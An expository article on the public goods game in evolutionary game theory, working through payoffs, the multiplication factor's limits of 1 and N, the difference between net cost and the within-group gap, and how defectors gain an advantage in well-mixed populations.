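# The public goods game in evolutionary game theory: payoffs, the multiplication factor and the advantage of defectors

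## What a public goods game is and why evolutionary theory studies it

The public goods game is a model of cooperation in groups. Each member decides whether to contribute to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a fixed factor and divided equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. Economists use the game in the laboratory to study how people behave when private and common interests diverge. Evolutionary biologists use it to ask how cooperation among unrelated individuals can arise and last, given that those who contribute nothing always earn more than the contributors in their group.

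Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) give a simple example in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*. An experimenter gives six players one dollar each and invites them to put it into a pool, then triples the pool and divides it equally among all six. If everybody pays, six dollars become eighteen and each player leaves with three. But each dollar paid in returns only 50 cents to the payer, because the tripled dollar is split six ways. If five players pay and one does not, the pool grows from five dollars to fifteen and every player receives 2.50. The player who kept the dollar leaves with 3.50, but would have left with 3.00 by paying. If only one player pays, that player ends up with 50 cents and the others with 1.50 each. Whatever the others do, paying costs the payer a net 50 cents and gives each of the other five players 50 cents.

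Every version of the game has a group size N, an endowment e that each player holds before deciding, a contribution c and a multiplication factor r. In this example, N is six, e and c are each one dollar, and r is three. A player who pays c is a cooperator, and a player who pays nothing and still takes a share is a defector. The marginal per capita return, r/N, is the amount a player gets back from each unit contributed, and here it is one half.

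In economics, a public good is a benefit that a group cannot withhold from any of its members, whether or not they helped produce it. Street lighting is a common example, since a lamp shines equally on households that paid for it and households that did not. Free riding means enjoying such a benefit while leaving others to provide it. The incentive to free ride can create a social dilemma. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines this as a situation in which each individual receives more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all receive more if all cooperate than if all defect. Van Lange and colleagues (2013) count that article among the first formal uses of the term. The six-dollar game meets both conditions, because a player gains 50 cents by keeping the dollar, but each player receives three dollars if all contribute and only one dollar if none do.

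### From the commons to the laboratory

The reasoning is much older than the game. In 1832 William Forster Lloyd, a political economist at Oxford, asked why the cattle on common pastures were "so puny and stunted", according to Econlib, an online economics library. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the answer famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herdsman who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps all the proceeds from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Each therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin applied the same calculation to pollution, where a factory owner finds that his share of the cost of dirty water is less than the cost of cleaning his waste. Cleaning one's waste is in this sense a contribution to a public good, and the commons is a public goods game in which players take from a shared resource instead of giving to it.

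Dawes noticed that Hardin's arithmetic was incomplete. Hardin put the herdsman's gain at nearly +1 and his loss at a fraction of −1, but if the total damage is no more than 1, the group loses nothing. Dawes gave numbers that do produce a dilemma. Ten bulls on a pasture reach 1,000 pounds each, but eleven reach only 900. The herdsman who adds the eleventh bull now owns 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, while the total on the pasture falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. The public goods game similarly requires the multiplication factor r to be greater than 1, because otherwise the pool does not grow and the group gains nothing from contributing.

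The economist Thomas Schelling came to the problem through ice hockey. After a professional player suffered a serious head injury, *Newsweek* quoted another player: "It's foolish not to wear a helmet. But I don't". He explained that the others went without, and that most players felt the same way. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) looked for a definition that would fit such choices among any number of people. He found that it matters a good deal how large a coalition must be for its members to gain by cooperating even if everyone outside it free rides. In the six-dollar game, the minimum is three. If two players pay, each just gets their dollar back. If three pay, each leaves with 1.50, more than the dollar they would have had if nobody had paid, while the three free riders leave with 2.50 each. A coalition can thus leave its members better off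 than general defection would, even though each member would gain more by staying out.

In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists studied such situations in the laboratory using commons dilemmas, prisoner's dilemmas and public goods tasks, according to the National Research Council's *The Drama of the Commons* (2002). In the "give some" game, which Dawes describes, each of five players either keeps eight dollars or has the experimenter give three dollars to each of the other four. Each player receives twelve dollars if all give and eight if all keep, yet whatever the others do, a player is eight dollars better off keeping. Experimental economists came to favor games with a common pool. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries* (Hauert and Szabó, 2003) describes a version in which four players receive ten dollars each and may invest any part of it in a pool that the experimenter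 doubles. People in such experiments often invest a good deal at first, although selfish players are predicted to invest nothing.

Biologists had meanwhile arrived at a similar structure from genetics. In 1975 the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton published a paper that Khan explains in *Innate social aptitudes of man*. Hamilton imagined organisms that live in groups until maturity, scatter, and form new groups at random. An altruist gives up some of its own fitness (its expected number of offspring) and adds a larger amount to the combined fitness of the rest of its group. When groups form at random, altruists become rarer at a rate that depends only on the cost of altruism. The size of the benefit makes no difference because altruists and non-altruists are equally likely to receive it. It matters only if there is assortment, meaning that altruists share groups with one another more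 often than they would by chance.

Evolutionary theorists simplified the laboratory game. A person in an experiment may invest four dollars out of ten, but Hauert and Szabó let players contribute only a fixed amount c or nothing. The population can then be described by a single number, the fraction x who cooperate.

### Payoff without reasoning

Unlike players in an economics experiment, who read instructions, think about the others and choose, individuals in the evolutionary version each have a strategy, either cooperate or defect. They inherit it from a parent or copy it from someone else. In the model of Hauert and colleagues, individuals have their strategies before the groups form and do not adjust them to the other members of their group. The payoff from the game determines how fast a strategy spreads.

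In biology, a payoff in the game stands for reproductive success. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a colony of microbes in which some cells release a useful chemical. The chemical diffuses quickly and benefits every cell, including those that make none, but only the producers bear the metabolic burden of making it. If cells multiply in proportion to their net benefit, the non-producers leave more descendants, though no cell has decided to exploit another. Biologists likewise judge whether an act is altruistic by its effect on reproductive fitness, regardless of any intention behind it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains.

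Among people, payoff can represent the chance of being imitated. Hauert and colleagues describe a simple rule in which a player occasionally picks another at random and, if the other has earned more, adopts their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Players can follow this rule without understanding the game. In a large population, it leads to the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. Natural selection among microbes leads to the same equation.

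Dawes objected to Hardin that a situation can have the payoffs of a social dilemma without everyone in it defecting. Many people give money to public television or take the trouble to vote, although their own contribution makes practically no difference to the result. They have reasons that the external payoffs leave out, such as conscience, social norms or concern for others. This objection has less force in an evolutionary model, where payoffs represent how well a strategy spreads. Conscience may still lead an individual to contribute, but if contributing lowers the number of that individual's offspring or imitators, that sort of conscience becomes rarer. This stricter conclusion holds only if the payoffs describe what actually makes a strategy spread, and for a living population that has to be measured.

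### What "well-mixed" assumes

A strategy's payoff depends on the strategies of the other players in the group, so a model has to specify who meets whom. The simplest choice is a well-mixed population, in which groups form at random and anyone may meet or imitate anyone. In Perc and colleagues' description, the N − 1 others in a player's group are drawn at random from an infinitely large population, and cooperators and defectors are equally likely to draw a cooperator.

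If half the population cooperates in the six-dollar game, cooperators and defectors will each find, on average, 2.5 cooperators among the other five members of their group. A particular cooperator may by chance be grouped with five defectors or five cooperators, but these differences average out over many groups.

The assumption of a well-mixed population also covers who copies and competes with whom. A player may imitate anyone, including members of groups the player has never joined, and a microbe's offspring compete with those of the whole population. Real populations can depart from random grouping, unrestricted competition, or both. Perc and colleagues mention yeast colonies in which only some cells produce invertase, an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell. Modeling such a colony would require knowing how the cells are arranged in space and how fast the biochemical processes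 run.

Few populations are strictly well mixed, but the assumption is a useful baseline because it removes any advantage that cooperators might gain from meeting one another. Without that advantage, the population ends in full defection whenever the multiplication factor r is smaller than the group size, as *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (2010) notes.

### The prisoner's dilemma with many players

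With only two players, the game is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of cooperation. The name comes from a story about two prisoners whom a district attorney questions separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get lighter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess. The two-player public goods game has the same structure. If each player has one dollar and the multiplication factor r is 1.5, both leave with $1.50 when both pay into the pool, and both keep their dollar when neither pays. If only one pays, that player leaves with $0.75 and the other with $1.75. Each player does better by not paying, whatever the other does, but both do worse when neither pays than when both do.

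The connection extends to groups of any size. Hauert and Szabó showed that the payoffs of the public goods game are exactly those of a set of two-person prisoner's dilemmas in which every member plays once against each of the others. In each encounter a cooperator gives the partner a benefit β at a cost γ, where

β = rc/N and γ = c(N − r) / (N(N − 1)).

For the six-dollar game, β is 50 cents and γ is 10 cents. A cooperator meets five partners, spends 50 cents in all and gives each partner 50 cents, the same result as paying into the pool. The benefit exceeds the cost when r > 1, and cooperation costs something when r < N. Dawes credits Hamburger (1973) with an equivalence of this kind. The equivalence holds only if each further contribution adds the same amount to everyone's share.

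Even if a group game is only a bundle of pair games, groups need separate study because repeated play works differently in them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the harm of a defection falls on one person, who knows who caused it and can defect in return. Cooperation can become established this way if another round is likely enough. In a large group, the harm is spread over many people and the defector may remain anonymous. Dawes argued that for these reasons the repeated two-person game, which psychologists had by then studied in perhaps a thousand experiments, does not represent social dilemmas in general.

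Retaliation in a group also harms cooperators. A player in the six-dollar game can punish a defector only by keeping the next dollar, which takes 50 cents from each of the other five players, cooperators included. Hauert and colleagues cite Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1988 analysis of the repeated many-person dilemma for the conclusion that retaliation fails when many players take part. Similarly, Peña and Nöldeke (2018) cite 1988 experiments by Isaac and Walker in which voluntary contributions fell in larger groups, though group size affected contributions there in other ways besides making retaliation fail.

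Takezawa, in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, called Boyd and Richerson's conclusion premature. Boyd and Richerson's players followed a trigger strategy, either cooperating fully or stopping, depending on how many others had cooperated before. Takezawa let players raise or lower their contributions gradually in response to the group's average and found that this change alone altered the results significantly. The theory is still better supported for pairs. According to *Hunter-Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, reciprocating strategies in pairs persist once they are common and can spread from rarity if the members of a population are modestly related, but it is unclear whether they can spread from rarity at all in larger groups.

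## Payoffs of cooperators and defectors in one group

A group has N members, k of whom cooperate. Each cooperator pays c, so the pool holds kc. Multiplication turns this into rkc, and equal division gives every member rkc/N. A defector adds this share to an untouched endowment e. A cooperator receives the same share but has already paid c out of the endowment. At the end of the game they hold

defector: e + rkc/N

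cooperator: e + rkc/N − c

Here k is the number of cooperators in the group, including the one whose payoff the second formula gives. In the six-dollar game with one defector, k is five.

### What the endowment does

Evolutionary models usually leave out the endowment e. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, write the payoffs as rkc/N for defectors and rkc/N − c for cooperators, so each player earns nothing in a group of defectors and (r − 1)c in a group of cooperators. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) has the same two values, 0 and r − 1, for a contribution of one unit. Payoffs in this form measure the change from the endowment, so a payoff of −0.4 means that the player ends with 0.4 less than at the start. The final amount is never negative, because c is at most e and a share of the pool is never below zero.

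Omitting the endowment e doesn't change the results when only differences between payoffs matter, because e appears in every payoff and cancels. This holds when a player compares contributing with not contributing, and when an observer compares a cooperator with a defector in the same group. It also holds in the replicator equation, where an endowment that everyone holds raises a strategy's payoff and the population average by the same amount.

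This cancellation requires everyone to start with the same endowment e. If one member starts with 20 units and another with 10, contributing costs each of them the same, but the richer one may contribute and still finish ahead of a poorer defector. Someone who copies the highest earner might then copy a contributor who is ahead only because of a larger endowment.

An endowment given to everyone also does not fully cancel out when selection depends on ratios. In the Moran process, a standard model of births and deaths in a population of fixed size, an individual's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness. Suppose a defector gains 1.8 and a cooperator 0.8. If fitness equalled these gains, the defector would be 2.25 times as fit. An endowment of 1 for both reduces the ratio to 1.56, and an endowment of 10 reduces it to 1.09. The defector keeps its advantage, but selection is weaker.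 Hauert and McAvoy give the general result for very large populations: evolution is fast where average fitness is low and slow where it is high, while the equilibria and their stability stay the same. They also consider fitness that grows exponentially with payoff, in which case a common endowment multiplies everyone's fitness by the same factor, which cancels out.

### Contributions of any size

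In economic experiments the endowment stays in the formula, because players hold tokens worth real money and choose how many to part with. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Beliefs to Explain Group Size and MPCR*, gave each player 10 tokens to divide between a private account, which returns them unchanged, and a public account, which works like the pool. If player i pays in cᵢ, that player ends with

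e − cᵢ + (r/N)(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N).

*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) uses the same expression but writes r/N as m. The "MPCR" in Gächter and Marino Fages's title stands for the marginal per capita return, r/N, but Hauert and McAvoy use that term for r itself.

*Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (2009) bases a computer simulation on a well-known public goods experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. Players could pay in anything from 0 to 20 units, and the experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6. Each unit paid in returned 0.4 to every member, so the groups had four players. Suppose that four players with 20 units each pay in 20, 10, 5 and 0. The pool of 35 grows to 56, everyone receives 14, and the players finish with 14, 24, 29 and 34. Players who paid in more finish with less, and the gap between any two players' final holdings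 equals the difference between their contributions. Together they hold 101 units, up from 80. If all had paid in 20, each would have finished with 32.

The evolutionary game is the special case in which every cᵢ is either 0 or c.

### A group of five

Let N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, and leave out e. Each contribution becomes three units, and each of the five members, including the contributor, receives 0.6.

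| Cooperators in the group (k) | Each defector | Each cooperator | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 5 | – | 2.0 | 10 |

In every mixed group, from one cooperator to four, a defector's payoff exceeds a cooperator's by exactly 1, the contribution c. This within-group gap is the same in every row because cooperators and defectors receive identical shares and differ only in whether they contributed.

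The multiplication factor changes the size of the shares but not the gap between cooperators and defectors. If r were 7, a lone cooperator in this group would earn 0.4 and the four defectors 1.4 each. The cooperator would be better off than if nobody had contributed, but would still earn one unit less than each defector. Hauert and Szabó note that defectors still earn more than cooperators within the group when r is larger than N. According to Hauert and McAvoy, the gap stays at c even if the multiplication factor varies with the number of contributors.

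A defector would lose less by contributing than the within-group gap. The switch adds a cooperator to the group, so the player's new payoff is one row down. A defector alongside two cooperators earns 1.2, but would earn 0.8 as the third cooperator. The loss is 0.4, which Sasaki and Uchida (2012) call the net cost, c(1 − r/N), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*. It is smaller than the gap because 0.6 of the player's own unit comes back. That unit also gives 0.6 to every other member, including each remaining defector. The gap is therefore the 0.4 that a cooperator loses by contributing plus the 0.6 that a defector receives from that contribution.

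Broom, Pattni and Rychtář (2018), in *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, treat the two comparisons as separate temptations to defect. Defectors may do better than the cooperators in their group, and a cooperator may gain by switching to defection. They call a game a social dilemma in the full sense only if both conditions hold for every group composition. If one of them fails in some groups, they call the game a relaxed social dilemma. The game in the table meets both conditions in every row.

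The group's total payoff, shown in the last column, instead rises with cooperation. Each contribution adds (r − 1)c, here two units, so the group earns most when nobody defects. The gap between defectors and cooperators also applies only within a single group. A cooperator whose four partners all cooperate earns 2.0, while a defector in a group with three cooperators earns 1.8. How often players are grouped with cooperators can therefore matter as much as who earns more within each group.

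### One group game as several pair games

Hauert and Szabó's equivalence between the public goods game and a set of two-person games follows from these payoffs. The two-person game is the donation game, which *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) describes as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player can give the other a benefit at a smaller personal cost. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, sets the cost at 5 dollars and the benefit at 15. Giving leaves a player 5 dollars worse off than not giving, whatever the other does, a property game theorists call equal gains from switching.

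To find donation games inside the group game, split a cooperator's payoff according to whose contribution it came from. Of the k contributions in the pool, k − 1 came from other members, and each is worth rc/N to this player. The player's own contribution also returns rc/N, but it cost c. The payoff is therefore

rkc/N − c = (k − 1) × rc/N − c(1 − r/N).

The first term on the right is a benefit of rc/N from each partner who cooperates. The second is a cost that doesn't depend on what the partners do, so it can be divided evenly among them. A defector pays no such cost and receives rc/N from each of the k cooperators. These payoffs are the same as those from playing one donation game with each of the other N − 1 members. A cooperator gives each partner a benefit of rc/N, at a total cost of c(1 − r/N) across all N − 1 games.

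In the group of five, a cooperator gives each partner a benefit of 0.6 at a total cost of 0.4, or 0.1 per partner. Two cooperators who meet earn 0.5 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 0.1 and the defector gains 0.6. If the group has three cooperators, each meets two cooperators and two defectors and earns 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, as in the table. A defector in that group meets three cooperators and one defector and earns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

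The translation assumes that a player makes the same move towards every partner, because a payment into the pool cannot benefit only some members. It also assumes that every pair in the group can meet. Hauert and McAvoy point out that this may be impossible in a structured population, where some members of a group may have no direct contact with one another.

### When contributors get nothing back

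So far, contributors have shared in the proceeds of their own payments. In another version, the multiplied contribution goes only to the other N − 1 members. Sigmund sets the two side by side as the "self-returning" and "others-only" games. In the others-only game, each contribution gives every other member rc/(N − 1), and the payoffs without e are

defector: rkc/(N − 1)

cooperator: r(k − 1)c/(N − 1) − c

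With N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1 as before, each contribution is worth 0.75 to each of the other four.

| Cooperators in the group (k) | Each defector | Each cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.75 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| 5 | – | 2.0 |

Full cooperation pays each player (r − 1)c, or 2.0 here, in both versions. But a defector who switches to cooperation loses all of c in this version, compared with only 0.4 in the self-returning game. The gap between defectors and cooperators in the same group is also wider, at 1.75, because a defector avoids the cost and receives a share of every contribution, while a cooperator receives no share of its own. This gap is c + rc/(N − 1), so it grows with r, unlike the gap in the self-returning game.

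The others-only game is also harder on cooperators because each unit they lose benefits the others less. In the self-returning game, a contributor loses 0.4 units net and gives the other four members 2.4 units in total, or six units for every unit lost. In the others-only game, a contributor loses one unit and gives them three.

De Silva, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Freedom, enforcement, and the social dilemma of strong altruism*, relate the two versions to a distinction from biology between "weak" altruism, in which the contributor receives a share of the benefit, and "strong" altruism, in which only others do. They concede that "public goods game" is a poor name for the others-only version, since it excludes contributors from the good they helped to produce, and they prefer "joint effort game". Broom and colleagues treat the same payoffs as a "Charitable Prisoner's Dilemma". Their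 groups vary in size, and they assume that a cooperator who ends up alone pays the cost and gets nothing.

The others-only rule nonetheless has a practical use. De Silva and colleagues trace it to experiments that Toshio Yamagishi published in 1986. Yamagishi wanted to study public goods in very large groups, where a person's own contribution brings that person almost nothing, but could only run small ones. In a group of a thousand with r = 3, a contributor gets back 0.003 of each unit. Removing the return gives members of a small group nearly the same incentive. The small group still differs from the large one, because with five members each unit contributed adds a noticeable 0.75 to what every other member receives.

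With two players, the others-only game is a donation game with benefit rc and cost c. Sigmund's amounts of 5 and 15 dollars correspond to c = 5 and r = 3. With the same numbers, the self-returning game would not be a dilemma, because a player who paid in 5 dollars would get 7.50 back. Contributing to the others-only game is a loss to the contributor for any r and any group size, but in the self-returning game it is a loss only when r < N.

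## The multiplication factor and its two limits, 1 and N

In the self-returning game, r determines whether contributing is a loss. If j of the other N − 1 members cooperate, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating changes their payoff from e + rjc/N to e + r(j + 1)c/N − c. The difference is the net cost of contributing, c(1 − r/N). Because j cancels, the net cost is the same however many of the others contribute.

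### Net cost and within-group gap

The net cost and the within-group gap are easy to confuse, partly because their published formulas look similar. Funk and Hauert (2019), in *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games*, subtract a defector's payoff from a cooperator's and get −c(1 − r/N). Hauert and McAvoy do the same subtraction and get −c. Both results are correct because the two papers count cooperators differently. Hauert and McAvoy count the cooperators in the whole group, so their cooperator and defector belong to the same group and share the same pool. Funk and Hauert count the cooperators among the other N − 1 members, so their cooperator and defector have equally cooperative companions, but the cooperator's pool holds one more contribution.

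In a group of five with c = 1, the net cost and the gap respond to r as follows.

| r | Net cost of contributing | Within-group gap | Each player's gain if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | −0.4 | 1 | 6 |

### Where the dilemma begins and ends

Each player gains (r − 1)c if all cooperate and nothing if none do. A group of cooperators therefore does better than a group of defectors when r is greater than 1.

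The upper limit comes from the net cost of contributing one unit, 1 − r/N, which is positive when r is less than N. Defection is then dominant, meaning that it gives a player a higher payoff than cooperation whatever the others do. Universal defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This remains true when players can make partial contributions, because every unit given has the same net cost, so the best amount to give is zero. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* reaches this conclusion for contributions of any size.

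The dilemma exists when 1 < r < N. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), a study of public goods experiments in 134 Honduran villages, states both limits in the assumption that contributing is "socially efficient, privately costly". Its groups had five members, so r had to lie between 1 and 5.

The same limits appear in Schelling's question about the smallest coalition that gains by cooperating. If m players cooperate and everyone else defects, each cooperator earns rmc/N − c, which is positive when m is greater than N/r. This threshold is N at r = 1, where the whole group breaks even, and 1 at r = N, where a lone contributor does. Between the limits, a player loses by contributing alone, but a large enough coalition gains. The coalition must include the whole group only when r is at most N/(N − 1), which is 1.25 in a group of five.

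### Below 1, at N and above N

When r is less than 1, the pool shrinks. In a group of five with r = 0.5, a contribution of one unit becomes half a unit, or 0.1 for each member. The contributor loses 0.9, the other four gain 0.4 between them, and the group loses 0.5 overall. Defection is still dominant, and it is now also best for the group. At r = 1, a contribution transfers 0.2 to each of the other four members and leaves the group's total unchanged.

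The net cost of contributing falls steadily as r rises, from 0.9 at r = 0.5 to 0.8 at r = 1 and 0.4 at r = 3, so an individual's incentives do not change abruptly at r = 1. If strategies spread according to their payoffs, cooperators can decline whether r is below or above 1, but their decline lowers the population's average payoff only when r is above 1.

At r = N, a contributor gets back exactly what they put in, and Hauert and McAvoy call such contributions "cost-free". A player who cares only about their own payoff is indifferent between contributing and not contributing. The rest of the group strongly prefers that the player contribute, because each other member gains c from the contribution. The contributor still ends up c behind any defector in the group.

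When r is greater than N, players gain by contributing. With r = 7 in a group of five, a contribution of one unit returns 1.4 to each member, so the contributor gains 0.4. Funk and Hauert note that the interests of the individual and the group align only in this range. A player who withholds the unit gives up the 0.4, but each of the other four members loses 1.4, so the withholder gains one unit relative to each of them. Hauert and McAvoy call this spite, since the player accepts a loss in order to harm others more.

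Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, distinguishes strong from weak altruism. Both kinds of altruist do worse than the selfish members of their own group, but strong altruists also do worse than if they had been selfish themselves, while weak altruists do better. In the public goods game, contributing is strong altruism when r < N and weak altruism when r > N. De Silva and colleagues used the same two words to distinguish whether the contributor receives a share of the benefit. According to *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, an altruist who receives a share can be strong or weak in the first sense, depending on how the benefit compares with the cost, while an altruist who helps only others is always strong.

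Whether the gap or the net cost governs behavior depends on how players revise their strategies. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, analyzed populations in which everyone shares one pool and players occasionally switch strategy at random. They proved that when players copy those who earn more, under a family of rules that includes the Moran process, cooperators make up at most half of the population in the long run, which is the share that random switching alone would produce. This holds even when r is greater than N, because copying depends on comparisons with groupmates, and defectors always earn more than cooperators in the same group. Under one common copying rule, r has no effect on the level of cooperation, because the pool cancels out of the difference between two players' payoffs.

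The result was different when each player compared their current payoff with what the other choice would have given them. The share of cooperators then exceeded one half exactly when r exceeded N.

A population that shares one pool is an extreme case. If groups form at random from a very large population, selection depends on the net cost of contributing, and cooperation spreads once r exceeds N. The payoffs in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* imply a somewhat higher threshold in a population of finite size Z.

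People, too, may care about how they do relative to others. Saijo and Nakamura (1995), in *The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, found that players did not contribute fully even when doing so would have earned them the most, and interpreted this as spite.

### Two meanings of "marginal per capita return"

Economists usually describe the game by r/N, the marginal per capita return. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, define it as the ratio of benefits to costs for a player who moves one token from a private account to the group account. If a token is worth one cent when kept and gives each member 0.3 cents when contributed, the return is 0.3. If the kept token were worth two cents, the return would be 0.15. The game is a dilemma when this return lies between 1/N and 1.

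Hauert and McAvoy use "marginal per capita return" for r, which other authors call the enhancement factor or the total return to cooperation. Economists use the phrase for r/N, and the difference can reverse a conclusion. In one of Hauert and McAvoy's examples, groups have eight members and r = 5, so contributing is a loss because 5 is less than 8. An economist who read 5 as the marginal per capita return in the usual sense would think that each unit contributed returned five units to the contributor, when it returns only 5/8, or 0.625.

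### Larger groups

How group size affects the cost of contributing depends on whether r or r/N stays constant as the group grows. The next table shows both cases for c = 1. In the first, r stays at 3. In the second, r/N stays at 0.3, so r rises in proportion to N.

| Group size N | r/N when r = 3 | Net cost when r = 3 | r when r/N = 0.3 | Net cost when r/N = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
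| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 30 | 0.7 |

If r stays at 3 as the group grows, the net cost of contributing rises towards the full contribution, c = 1, because each player's share of their own contribution becomes negligible. Full cooperation still earns each player 2, but contributors gain from cooperating only if they make up more than a third of the group. That takes at least two players out of four or five, four out of ten, and 34 out of a hundred.

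With r/N fixed at 0.3, the net cost of contributing is the same in a group of any size, and the smallest coalition that gains is always four players. The gain from full cooperation grows with the group, from 0.2 per player in a group of four to 29 in a group of a hundred. A large group therefore has much more to lose from defection, although its members have no stronger reason to defect.

A fixed r describes a good that people use up, such as a catch of fish that feeds each person less when more people share it. A fixed r/N describes a good like street lighting, where an extra household does not make the lamp dimmer for the rest. The evolutionary literature generally keeps r fixed, so Hauert and McAvoy unsurprisingly find cooperation harder to achieve in larger groups.

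Experimental economists often hold r/N fixed instead. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* set it at 0.3 for groups of 10 and of 100, so that the predicted contribution was zero in both. This made r 3 in the small groups and 30 in the large ones. Isaac and colleagues gave groups of 100 a marginal per capita return (r/N) of 0.75, so r was 75.

The choice also affects how to read Isaac and Walker's 1988 experiments, which Peña and Nöldeke cited as evidence that contributions fall in larger groups. Isaac and colleagues report that the larger groups in those experiments free-rode more only when the increase in size lowered the marginal per capita return. Likewise, *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015) reports that larger groups cooperated more when the total benefit of full cooperation grew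 with N, and less when it stayed constant.

### Players with different multipliers

So far every player's contribution has been multiplied by the same r. In practice, one person's hour of work or dollar of spending may do more for the group than another's. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, let each player i have a contribution cᵢ and a multiplier rᵢ. When player i switches, the other players' contributions to the pool stay as they were and cancel out of the comparison. The net cost for that player is

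cᵢ(1 − rᵢ/N).

Player i loses by contributing if their own multiplier rᵢ is less than N and gains if it is greater than N, whatever multipliers the other players have.

Foster and colleagues give an example of three players with multipliers of 1, 3 and 9 and contributions of 1, 2 and 3. Contributing lowers the first player's payoff by 0.67, leaves the second's unchanged, and raises the third's by 6. In their model, players compare their payoff with what they would get from the alternative, respond imperfectly to the difference, and sometimes switch at random. In the long run, the first player cooperates about 27 percent of the time, the second 50 percent and the third 90 percent. The third player still earns less than the free riders when contributing alone, because the pool grows to 27 and everyone receives 9, which leaves the contributor with 6 and the other two with 9 each.

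Group size can determine whether a player gains or loses by contributing. With a multiplier of 7, a player who contributes two units gains 0.8 in a group of five but loses 1.93 in a group of 200. Foster and colleagues conclude that cooperation in large groups requires multipliers that grow with N.

Inequality complicates the lower limit as well. When all players are alike, r > 1 ensures that cooperation earns more for the group and for every member. When players are unequal, the group can gain while one member loses. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, studied pairs in which one player had an endowment of 36 and the other 12. If both have a multiplier of 1.6 and contribute everything, the pool of 48 grows to 76.8 and each receives 38.4. The richer player gains 2.4 and the poorer player gains 26.4.

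Now suppose that the richer player has a multiplier of 1.3 and the poorer one 1.9. Both numbers lie between 1 and N, which is 2 here, so each player would still do better by giving less. If both contribute everything, each receives 34.8 and their combined holdings rise from 48 to 69.6. But the richer player began with 36 and would have been better off if nobody had contributed. Wang and colleagues found that in their own treatment where the richer player was less productive, that player had no reason to contribute the whole endowment even if the game was repeated endlessly.

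## Selection in a large well-mixed population

A strategy spreads according to the average payoff its players earn over all the groups they join. This average depends on how many cooperators a player can expect to meet. A few lines of algebra give the average if all players have the same endowment, contribution and multiplier, and groups form at random in a very large population.

### Average payoffs when groups form at random

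Suppose that a fraction x of the population cooperates. A player joins a group of N, and the other N − 1 members come from the population at random. Each of them is a cooperator with probability x, as if N − 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x had settled their strategies. The number of cooperators among them, j, therefore follows the binomial distribution. The probability of meeting exactly j cooperators is

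(N − 1)! / (j! (N − 1 − j)!) × x^j × (1 − x)^(N − 1 − j)

and the average of j is (N − 1)x. The player's own strategy does not appear in the formula, so cooperators and defectors can expect exactly the same company.

In a group of five with r = 3 and c = 1, drawn at random from a population in which half the players cooperate, a player's four co-players include 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 cooperators with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Leaving out the endowment, a defector earns 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 or 2.4 in these cases, and a cooperator earns 0.4 less in each. Defectors therefore average 1.2 and cooperators 0.8, so selection reduces the share of cooperators.

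| Cooperators among the other four | Probability | Defector's payoff | Cooperator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Average: 2 | | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The defector is ahead by 0.4 in every row, and so also on average. Each additional cooperator adds the same amount, rc/N, to a player's payoff, so the average payoffs depend only on the average number of cooperators met:

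defector: P_D = rc(N − 1)x/N

cooperator: P_C = rc(N − 1)x/N − c(1 − r/N)

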